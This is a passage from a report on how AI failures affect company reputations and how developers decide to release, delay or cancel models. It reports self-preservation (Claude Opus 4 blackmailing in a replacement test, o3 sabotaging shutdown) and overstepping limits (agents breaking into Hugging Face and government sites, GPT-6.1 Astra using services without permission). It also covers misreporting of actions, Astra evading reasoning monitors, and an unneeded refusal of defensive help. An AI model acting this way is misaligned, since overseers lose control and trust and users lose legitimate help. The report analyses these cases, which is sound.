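In *The AI Double Standard* (2025), Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis tested how blame spreads, using written scenarios about an assistant that behaved immorally. In their first experiment, with 720 participants, a chatbot's misconduct lowered opinions of chatbots in general, but a human assistant's misconduct lowered opinions of human assistants about as much. In the second, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name and was described simply as an AI or a human. The AI's misconduct again lowered opinions of other AIs, but the human's did not lower opinions of other people. Giving a model its own name and character may therefore do little to protect its developer's competitors,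 and Srinivasan and Abi's results suggest it makes people less forgiving of the developer.

### Matching the response to the blame

The American communication researcher Timothy Coombs set out situational crisis communication theory in *Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis* (2007). The theory sorts crises into three types, based on who seems responsible, and suggests a response to each. Coombs wrote before chat assistants existed, so the examples in this table are not his.

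| Type of crisis | Blame the company attracts | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Little | Someone forges a screenshot of an answer | Correct the falsehood |
| Accidental | Some | A model invents a fact despite reasonable testing | Explain that nobody intended the harm, or that it was limited |
| Preventable | A great deal | A company keeps a feature that it knows undresses real people | Apologise and compensate |

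In every case, the company should first tell people how to protect themselves and show concern for anyone hurt. A company with a bad record should respond as if the crisis were one level more serious, because people who remember the last failure will blame the company more for this one. By that rule, xAI could not treat Grok's praise of Hitler as an accident, because the incident came so soon after the "white genocide" replies.

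Coombs counted a product fault as accidental if a technical error caused it and preventable if human error did. This distinction matches how Srinivasan and Abi's participants judged plain algorithms, but it is hard to apply to a language model. Software produced the pictures of Black Nazi soldiers, but Google's tuning caused them. If Google had blamed "the model", it would have been putting its staff's choice in the milder, accidental category.

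Companies also disagree with their critics about which category a failure belongs to. Microsoft presented Tay as the victim of an attack, and OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death while it was changing ChatGPT. Coombs advised against combining denial with apology or excuses, since the messages contradict each other. But his theory is about reputation, and a company facing a lawsuit also has to consider how its statements could be used in court. An apology that reassures parents may also help the plaintiffs, so the company's lawyers may prefer that it deny responsibility, even if the denial contradicts its other messages.

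### Apology, denial and blaming the model

Whether an apology works depends on what people think went wrong. Kim, Ferrin, Cooper and Dirks tested this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004) by showing students a job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology restored more trust than a denial when she was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when she was accused of breaking them deliberately. This is because people expect someone who apologises for incompetence to learn from it, whereas they take an apology for dishonesty as confirmation that the person is dishonest.

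A company that apologises for a false answer is admitting a failure of competence. The state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of dishonesty, in the form of misleading people about safety, and the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests the company would gain by denying the charge. This holds only if the denial is not later disproved. Denial repaired trust better in the experiment when later evidence showed the accused to be innocent, and a company's internal messages may come out in court.

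In a 2008 experiment, Coombs and Holladay found that people reacted about as well to a company expressing sympathy or offering compensation as to a full apology. Either may be easier to give than an apology while a court is still deciding who was at fault.

Srinivasan and Abi's results don't show that a company can protect its reputation by blaming its AI. Their participants learned as a fact that an algorithm had made the mistake, and people may react differently when the company itself offers this as an excuse. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, and the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. The sum was only a few hundred dollars, but the argument brought Air Canada publicity around the world.

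After a failure, a company must also decide what remedy to promise. Srinivasan and Abi told 368 participants about the Fiat Chrysler recall and the company's remedy. When an algorithm had caused the defect, participants rated the company 4.71 if it promised more technological supervision and 4.13 if it promised more supervision by managers. When a human had caused the defect, they rated the company higher if it promised more supervision by managers. In the Texas McCombs article, Srinivasan says that a company using people to watch its algorithms may be wiser not to publicise it.

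That advice should not be taken far. In an experiment by Longoni and colleagues, an algorithm's earlier failure stopped counting against a second algorithm once a person made the final decision. Expected failure fell from 5.39 to 4.30, about the level for a person working alone. Both results can be right, because one study measured how much people like a company and the other measured how often they expect mistakes. "More managerial supervision" in a car factory is also vaguer than an official who decides each case. A company cannot have a person approve every answer from a chat assistant, but it could require approval before an agent sends money or contacts the police.

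### Telling people before someone else does

Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when an organisation reveals its own fault before a journalist or opponent does. Lawyers had long done this in court by mentioning a client's criminal record first. In a 2005 experiment, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that a company seemed more credible when it announced its own crisis, and that people then saw the crisis as less serious. Claeys and Cauberghe (2012) found that a company exposed by someone else needs to apologise or make amends to fare as well as one that speaks first and simply gives the facts.

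Early disclosure can earn a company better coverage, but it can also mean that more people hear about the fault. In a 2003 study by Arpan and Pompper, journalists and journalism students rated a company's spokesperson as more credible when the company disclosed a problem early, but they were also more interested in the story.

An incident in July 2026 shows the less favourable order, in which the victim discloses the failure before the company responsible does. On 16 July the model host Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had been responsible, according to *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026). By then people were already asking who was behind the break-in.

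### The reaction to Claude Opus 4's blackmail test

Anthropic went much further in May 2025 by disclosing a problem that had harmed nobody. With its new model Claude Opus 4, it released a 120-page system card, a document about the model's tests and risks. In one test, the model worked inside a fictional company and read in its e-mail that a newer system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. According to the system card, even when the replacement shared its values, the model threatened in 84 percent of runs to reveal the affair unless the company kept it running. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave little choice except blackmail or acceptance, and wrote that the model tended to use milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when they were available.

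Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, recounted headlines saying that Anthropic's model "will scheme" and had "resorted to blackmail". Many people were angrier about a different test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct. Some said on social media that they could no longer trust the model or Anthropic. Goldman defended the company's openness but worried that the backlash would lead competitors to publish less.

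There is some support for that worry. Anthropic drew bad publicity because it looked for the problem, as it did later with the incidents it found in its logs. In June 2025 it ran a similar scenario on 16 models from several developers, and leading models from Google, OpenAI and xAI also chose blackmail in about 80 percent of runs or more. Yet Claude remained the model people associated with blackmail. Goldman also noted that Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. But the companies made those decisions in March and April 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out, so the reaction to it cannot have caused them.

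Part of the case for openness is that some of the documents' readers are influential. Goldman quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that the people who need this information are a minority like him, trying to keep track of the technology. Such people advise governments and large customers, and their opinion may matter more to Anthropic than a week of jokes. Michael Gerstenhaber, an Anthropic product manager, told Goldman that the company hoped to push other developers to improve, in what it calls a "race to the top".

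Outsiders may also find the behaviour even if the company doesn't disclose it. Within days of OpenAI launching a website about its safety tests, the research group Palisade Research announced that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism meant to shut it down, even after being explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. OpenAI then faced the same kind of news story as Anthropic, but got no credit for disclosing the behaviour.

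Whether a company protects its reputation by publishing an alarming result depends heavily on the chance that somebody else would reveal it. If publishing does 20 units of damage to the company's reputation and exposure by somebody else does 100, publishing does less damage on average only when the chance of exposure is above 20 percent. Experiments on stealing thunder compare a company disclosing a fault with somebody else revealing it, and leave out the possibility that people never learn of it. For a test inside a company's own laboratory, that is often the most likely outcome. Independent testers such as Palisade raise the chance of exposure, which gives companies more reason to be honest.

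Anthropic does not seem to have lost much business over the blackmail test. Its annualised revenue passed $5 billion by August 2025, about five times the level at the start of the year. Programmers and companies accounted for most of that revenue, and they may have cared more about how well Claude wrote code than about the test. The growth does not show that openness builds trust.

### What people tell pollsters

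Most Americans doubt AI companies, though the figures depend heavily on the question. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about six in ten had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives the exact figure as 59 percent, but says these people "distrust" companies, which is stronger than Pew's wording. The figure for the government was higher, at 67 percent.

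The AI company Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, and The Decoder reported that only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about how AI is built and used. By contrast, Pew's figure means that up to about 40 percent could have at least some confidence. Both results can be true because someone can expect a company to behave fairly responsibly and still not want it to make the decisions.

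Americans have become more negative about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* reports on a June 2026 survey that asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. TechSpot reported that 52 percent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 percent in 2021, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that 39 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier, and that fewer trusted businesses to use it responsibly. The figure for harm had been 40 percent in 2023, before the scandals of 2025 and 2026, which makes it harder to blame the latest rise on them.

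People in other countries view AI more favourably. The media analysis firm CARMA surveyed 6,300 people in 19 countries and found that trust in AI rose from 26 to 30 percent between 2025 and 2026, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds*. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini was rising in nearly every market it tracked, with distrust concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. A developer that relies on American polls could misjudge its reputation in Brazil or Japan.

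Morning Consult also found that xAI's trust score fell the most of the brands it compared, by 5.5 points, while Gemini's rose by six and was the only one to rise consistently. xAI had the worst scandals, so its fall fits the view that scandals reduce trust, though Musk's political activities could equally explain part of it. Gemini's rise suggests that people forgive or forget, because Gemini had badly embarrassed Google two years earlier.

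### What newspapers wrote in the summer of 2026

News coverage became more critical of AI than the public in CARMA's 19 countries. For the report *Perceptions of AI: Progress Under Pressure*, Jennifer Sanchis and Vera Santos of CARMA analysed 3,481 articles published by 500 leading outlets in 44 markets between July and September 2026. The positive share of coverage fell to 32 percent, from 47 percent in the first half of the year, according to Doglu's account of their findings on a public relations news site.

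Balanced articles replaced most of the lost enthusiastic coverage, rising from 12 to 32 percent of the total. The remaining articles fell from 41 to 36 percent, so if they were mainly negative, hostile coverage became slightly less common. Coverage looks worse on a different measure, with CARMA classing 41 percent of it as presenting AI as a risk or harm, compared with 28 percent in 2025, although 59 percent still presented AI as an opportunity.

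The most quoted finding is that fear overtook excitement for the first time, by 38 percent to 32 percent of the emotions CARMA detected in September alone. CARMA linked the change in AI's image to the break-in at Hugging Face, which grew from a story about computer security into one about systems that people could not control. That is plausible, but many other things happened that quarter, and counting articles cannot separate their effects. CARMA also sells reputation measurement, so it benefits from reporting a sudden shift in reputation.

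### What people do

Chatbot use has risen quickly despite public distrust of AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 percent of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024, though Pew had changed the wording of the question. Adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48 percent), yet people under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

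ChatGPT provides the clearest evidence on whether people stop using a product after a specific failure. The share of US adults who used it rose from 34 percent in early 2025 to 44 percent a year later, and the Raine family sued OpenAI between the two surveys. MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), cited the market analysis firm Sensor Tower in reporting that ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in May 2026. Gemini had 950 million in July 2026, more than two years after Google had to withdraw its pictures of people. Bing also grew after its chatbot's strange conversations. The evidence on Grok is weaker because Pew gives no earlier figure to compare with the 8 percent of US adults who used it in February 2026, a month after the scandal over its pictures of real people.

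None of these failures visibly reduced use of the product in yearly surveys or monthly totals, but such figures can miss real losses. If 2 percent of ChatGPT's users left in disgust in a month when new users added 5 percent, the total would still grow by about 3 percent. People who must use a chatbot at work cannot easily leave, and someone who deletes an app after a scandal may return within weeks.

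MIT Technology Review suggested another explanation: people resent companies for pushing AI into every part of life more than they dislike the technology. Someone who feels that way might use ChatGPT every day and still vote for a candidate who promises to regulate it. The magazine counted more than 2,100 AI bills in US states, and a Gallup poll in May 2026 found that 71 percent of adults would oppose a new AI data centre in their area. A company that watches only its subscriber numbers would not notice this resentment until a legislature or planning board acted on it.

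Measuring the commercial damage properly would require weekly cancellation figures for the company whose AI failed and for its competitors, in the same countries, before and after the news. Comparing them would remove growth that all assistants share but, like an event study, would understate the loss if the failure had damaged trust in every assistant. Developers have these records for their own products, but outsiders mostly rely on estimates from firms such as Sensor Tower.

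## How companies decided to release, delay or withhold models

Before a release, a company has to guess how customers, staff and officials will react if the model fails. Companies seldom publish these guesses, but in a few cases they explained their decisions publicly or employees described the argument to reporters.

### GPT-2 in four stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening sentence in fluent English. It published only the smallest of four versions. The largest had 1.5 billion weights, about 12 times as many as the smallest. OpenAI said it feared people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others and mass-produce spam. It released the remaining versions in May, August and November.

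The usual practice was to publish everything at once. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford dissertation drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers, Shevlane explains that scientists in the field expect to download each other's models to check the results and build on them. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the reputation it risked was mainly its standing with these scientists.

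Some researchers were angry that OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model and spreading fear while making its research harder to reproduce. Others called the decision a publicity stunt. They had some grounds, because OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, and headlines about a text generator too dangerous to release made GPT-2 far more famous than a technical paper would have.

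But OpenAI's later conduct fits its stated reason fairly well. Between release stages, it worked with outside researchers to test how convincing the text was. On a ten-point scale, readers gave the second-smallest version 6.07 for credibility, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, it published the full model in November. OpenAI could have skipped the studies if it had wanted only publicity, although they were cheap and kept GPT-2 in the news.

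Shevlane stresses that the delay also depended on other people's cooperation. An undergraduate reproduced GPT-2 that summer and decided not to publish the result, but two young researchers from Brown University published a copy in August, more than two months before OpenAI released the full version.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the weights private and sold access through an API. This let it cut off abusive users and charge for use, so critics could no longer tell from the decision alone whether it was motivated by caution or commercial interest.

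### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted Google to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had refused, citing the company's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. In August 2022, Google let some people try LaMDA in a few narrow exercises, one of which limited the conversation to dogs.

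OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later CNBC reported on a staff meeting at which employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, answered that giving people wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, so it had to move "more conservatively than a small startup". People relied on Google search for facts, and Dean knew that language models made things up.

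Executives rarely name reputation so openly as a reason to wait. Dean was speaking to colleagues, which makes his remark more believable than a press release. But he was also answering an awkward question, and caution was a more flattering explanation than slowness. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on the search advertisements that earned most of its money.

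The caution did not last long. In January 2023 The New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and speed up its reviews. Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, with an advertisement whose error contributed to the fall in Alphabet's shares. Bloomberg reported that in March, shortly before Bard opened to the public, the head of Google's responsible AI group had overruled reviewers who thought it wasn't ready. She said she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior managers, who decided to launch Bard as an experiment.

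Google had more to lose by waiting after those ten weeks, because Microsoft was about to put OpenAI's technology into Bing. Google's own technology and the law had barely changed. The incumbent in the invented example also stopped waiting once it had more to lose by delaying. ChatGPT may also have made a release seem less risky by showing that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up. However, they had come to ChatGPT as a novelty, and they expected Google to be right.

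### Anthropic's restricted model and its dropped promise

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave it first to selected partners through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software. Keeping the model in-house would not have helped defenders, and a general release would have given it to attackers at the same time as defenders.

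OpenAI criticised the limits and then adopted similar ones. By the end of April it had restricted access to Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.5 model for security work, according to Clauday's *Sam Altman Eats His Words on Cyber Access*, a commentary on a TechCrunch story. Clauday attributes the reversal to the US government and doubts that OpenAI had changed its mind. If Clauday is right, OpenAI's restraint was at least partly political, though it kept the model from the same attackers whatever the motive.

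Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that the Pentagon still reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September.

Limiting access to Mythos cost Anthropic sales but also advertised the model. A bank may want a model more when it hears that the model is too good at breaking into computers to be sold yet. In a game-theoretic study, Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders a head start improves public welfare, so Anthropic's choice may have been right even if it also helped with marketing.

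Anthropic made another decision that year that cannot have been intended to win praise. It had promised to stop training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. In February it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. In the new text, Anthropic argues that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on.

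The argument is reasonable, and the five identical companies in the invented example faced the same problem. A company that simply wanted to keep up with its rivals would also make this argument. Still, Anthropic has been fairly consistent about it. In June it called for a global pause, which would bind everyone, but declined to promise a pause of its own.

Dropping the promise also had a legal advantage. The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI cited a safety pledge it had failed to keep, and a company that plans to sell shares has good reason to withdraw a promise it might break. The promise had improved Anthropic's image with little downside while no model came close to triggering it, but by 2026 it could have done the company serious harm.

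### OpenAI slows work on Astra

Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI did not find out for a week, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. On 7 August it announced that it was also slowing work on Astra, a new model that was not involved in the break-in, saying it "cannot rule out" that Astra has reached a critical level of skill at cyberattacks.

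OpenAI calls a model "critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards at that level. Releasing Astra on schedule would therefore have meant breaking or changing the policy. OpenAI began rewriting the policy that month, but it also slowed down.

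But competition gave companies a reason not to delay. In the same month, Anthropic published a 186-page report arguing that it did not need to pause because its safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Both companies were expected to go public, and if one released more slowly, the other could take its customers at a bad time.

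OpenAI had several reasons to accept that risk. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had always promised to act if its models' abilities got ahead of its safety work. It had also lost several senior safety staff, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the effort was sincere and told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, OpenAI's reputation among a few hundred employees may have influenced its decision more than the opinion of a billion users.

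OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay, while officials were working out how to review models before release. OpenAI had just let its agents attack another company, so it had an obvious interest in appearing responsible to those officials.

Outsiders disagreed about how much the slowdown meant. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed it and argued that what mattered was whether developers gave themselves enough time to meet reasonable standards. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to step in and said that keeping humans in charge would take "more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

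### The release of 3 September

On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra had indeed reached the critical level and that its safeguards were now sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, only 27 days after announcing the slowdown, though a spokesperson said that the July pause had already delayed work by some weeks.

*Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI used the time. The company trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. It reported that in a test with users who tried to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of such requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop an agent midway through a task. At first, only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, could use Astra's most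 advanced hacking abilities.

These precautions cost OpenAI money. Forlini reported that the company regarded security software as an important source of revenue, but it was now withholding the best version from most potential buyers. The monitoring also used a significant amount of computing power. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

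While Hugging Face was fighting off OpenAI's agents in July, it asked Anthropic's models for help. They refused because the work resembled hacking, so Hugging Face used an open-source Chinese model instead. The unnecessary refusal protected Anthropic from stories about its models helping hackers, but it led to a story about a careful company letting down the victim of an attack.

On release day OpenAI also reported, in *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor because it was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's software checks. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI released it anyway, on the grounds that without such instructions it broke safety rules less often than the earlier model. A company that cared only about looking safe would probably have left the weakness out of a launch announcement, unless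 it feared that somebody else would find it.

OpenAI was less modest in the rest of the launch. Its president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Semafor reported that OpenAI also said Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, and that it gave businesses access first so that they could fix their security weaknesses. Astra's hacking ability had delayed its release, but it also made the model sound impressive at launch.

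### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September, OpenAI called off the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model was less likely to give up on a difficult task, but it did worse on tests of whether it stayed within its instructions and told users truthfully what it had done.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said developers want a model that keeps working when it meets an obstacle but stays within its authority, in a statement quoted by Ha (2026) in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*. For example, an agent that cannot open a file it needs might give up too easily, or it might go too far and use someone else's password. Gangwar (2026), summarising the original Wall Street Journal story in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, reported that the model had used outside services without asking permission and misled people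 about which actions it had taken.

OpenAI could have launched the model with tighter monitoring, as it had with GPT-6 Astra, or limited it to a few partners. It did not explain why it rejected these options. A partial release would have been harder to defend than usual that week. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The company's annual developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives were both due the next day.

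Cancelling before the White House meeting may have helped OpenAI politically with people who feared AI, but it could have irritated President Trump, who opposed slowing AI down. It could also have given plaintiffs another example to cite in a lawsuit filed ten days earlier, in which chatbot subscribers alleged that OpenAI and three competitors had illegally agreed to slow development.

The experts quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly approved of the decision but disliked how it came about. Fazl Barez of Oxford called it great news, but wanted independent oversight and transparency about how companies make such decisions. He also warned that training a model to pass the tests it had failed might not fix the underlying fault. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's in London found the debate odd, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker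 should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to hurt anyone.

Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical, saying "the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see". In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for the decision but thought it reckless to let any private company make such a decision. He pointed out that competitors had every incentive to exploit the gap.

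On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI kept selling it. The company said that GPT-6.1 Astra had scored worse on alignment than GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI judged a new model partly by whether it behaved at least as well as the last one. That standard prevents behaviour from getting worse, but a fault in one version can still continue into the next.

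OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November supports this reading. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Mowshowitz adds that he already thought GPT-6 Astra was rather misaligned. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was misreporting its work. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but Mowshowitz's summary gives no figures for comparing it with GPT-6.1 Astra.

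Some early users complained instead that the new models stopped before finishing a task or got stuck in unproductive loops, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI replied that some of these reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Stopping early is the laziness that Jain had described, so OpenAI may have made its model more obedient but less useful. Customers notice the loss of usefulness within an hour, but they may never notice that an agent quietly exceeded its authority.

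### ChatGPT's adult mode

Sex raises different questions, because many people who object to a model that writes erotica find it distasteful, even if it harms nobody. In August 2025 an interviewer asked Altman to name a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. He answered that OpenAI hadn't put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT yet. Two months later he announced that from December ChatGPT would write erotica for verified adults, and said that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world".

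OpenAI missed that date and shelved adult mode indefinitely in March 2026. It said it wanted to study sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment over a longer period before deciding. Its method of estimating users' ages was not accurate enough, and its advisers worried about effects on mental health. The company was also dropping consumer projects to focus on coding and business tools. gentic.news' *OpenAI Shelves 'Adult Mode' Chatbot Indefinitely, Citing Safety Risks and Strategic Refocus* also mentions objections from staff.

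The difficulty of identifying minors would have been reason enough to hold back ChatGPT's erotica feature. If a million 16- and 17-year-olds use ChatGPT and the software mistakes 5 percent of them for adults, 50,000 minors could use the feature. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, and a transcript of ChatGPT writing erotica for a 15-year-old would have seriously damaged the company in court and in the press. Checking identity documents would catch more minors, but it would drive away many adults who don't want a company to keep a record linking their identity to the erotica they request.

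Leaving minors aside, the case against the feature is about brand. An adult who asks for an erotic story and gets one has little to complain about, but a school or an insurance company choosing an assistant may prefer one that isn't known for erotica, even if its own staff could never turn the feature on. In January xAI had faced a scandal over Grok's sexualised pictures of real people, made without their consent. Erotic stories written for adults are different, but many buyers would not have drawn the distinction. gentic.news thought less scrupulous competitors would meet the demand, which OpenAI could accept if business customers were worth more.

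### Separating the motives

People who vote to delay a model's release may do so for different reasons. A safety researcher may fear an attack on a hospital, while a lawyer may fear a lawsuit and a sales manager an angry customer. The company may therefore have no single motive, and it is more useful to ask whether it would have decided differently if one of these reasons had been absent.

Google's case comes closest to a test of this. Competition increased suddenly while most other things stayed the same, and Google released a chatbot within four months. Its earlier caution therefore depended on having no serious rival. Dean may well have been sincere about reputational risk, but Google was prepared to take that risk once the disadvantages of waiting became large enough.

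OpenAI's decision about the adult mode is much harder to interpret because, between October and March, the company discovered that its age checks were unreliable, watched xAI's scandal unfold and adopted a new business strategy. Any of these could explain the decision, so it is very weak evidence of which one OpenAI cared about most.

Another approach is to look at precautions the public cannot see. A company that cared only about its image would put most of its effort into the released product. OpenAI also paused training and isolated its internal test systems, which ordinary users would never notice. This is some evidence of concern for safety, but it would be stronger if the pause had come before July. By the time OpenAI paused training, the break-in at Hugging Face had just shown that an internal test could damage the company's reputation as badly as a released product.

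Safety and reputation conflict most clearly when the safer choice looks bad. Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause is an example if the company really believed that pausing while competitors continued would be dangerous. It accepted criticism in return for freedom to act, but that freedom also had great commercial value. The decision therefore suggests that Anthropic was not acting to protect its image, but does not show that it was acting for safety.

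Barez has asked for a way to see how companies reach these decisions, which would give outsiders better evidence than a statement issued on the day. If minutes showed that testers had recommended cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone scheduled the White House meeting, the political explanation would be much less convincing. But minutes written for outsiders would be less candid, and lawyers already advise companies to be careful about what they write down.

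### Whether restraint is good publicity

Critics of GPT-2, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra have all complained that calling a model too dangerous to release is a way of boasting about it. Jackson predicted that people would accuse OpenAI of cancelling its model to excite investors. He agreed that talk of danger had helped to make AI seem powerful, but thought that many people working on it were sincerely worried.

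A common objection to withholding models is that it costs companies revenue, and there is some evidence for this. After the cancellation, Jackson wrote, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI went into its developer conference without the product it had expected to show. Jackson also saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about model safety. Some of Anthropic's investors had wanted its chief executive to stop sounding so gloomy, although another told Axios that the warnings were credible.

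Still, the cost may have been modest. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived by 18 November, so the cancellation delayed OpenAI's next flagship by about three to seven weeks, depending on when in October the company had planned to launch. OpenAI also kept the underlying model for later versions and released cheaper GPT-6.1 models in the meantime. The company earns roughly $50 billion a year, or just under $1 billion a week. If a better flagship would have raised that by 5 percent, which is only a guess, the delay cost between $140 million and $340 million.

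OpenAI would need to gain or keep about 600,000 to 1.4 million subscribers, each paying $20 a month for a year, to recover the cost of the delay through a better image. ChatGPT has about a billion monthly users, so a very small change in opinion would be enough. The cost of the delay therefore does not prove that OpenAI was sincere. A delay is convincing evidence of sincerity only when it costs more than the goodwill could be worth, as an open-ended halt to training would.

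However, there is no sign that restraint wins customers in such numbers. Scandals did not visibly reduce the use of ChatGPT, Gemini or Bing, and people who don't leave over a failure are unlikely to subscribe because a company avoided one. Restraint is more likely to improve a company's reputation with smaller groups whose opinions matter more, such as researchers deciding where to work and officials deciding whether to legislate. OpenAI's willingness to cancel a flagship may well have been worth several hundred million dollars for its effect on these groups.

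Public debate also covers only the models that companies announce they are holding back. Developers probably abandon others without telling anyone, and those decisions would be the best evidence of sincere caution because they earn no praise. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in it. Forlini mentioned this in parentheses, and OpenAI has not published the model's name.

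## How companies assess a model before release

One person may make the final decision to release a model, relying on tests and reviews that others have carried out over weeks or months. This assessment starts with a list of possible uses and ends with a plan for switching the model off. This section uses an invented image model to show what each step might catch. The model draws pictures from written descriptions and edits photographs that users upload, and its developer wants to put it in an app with millions of users.

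### Uses and limits

The team first lists how people will use the model, including how they will misuse it. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, advise developers to record foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and to consider the effects on individuals, groups and society. For the image model, the uses might range from birthday cards to forged receipts. The people affected would include anyone in an uploaded photograph, so the team can identify harm to third parties before any of them complains.

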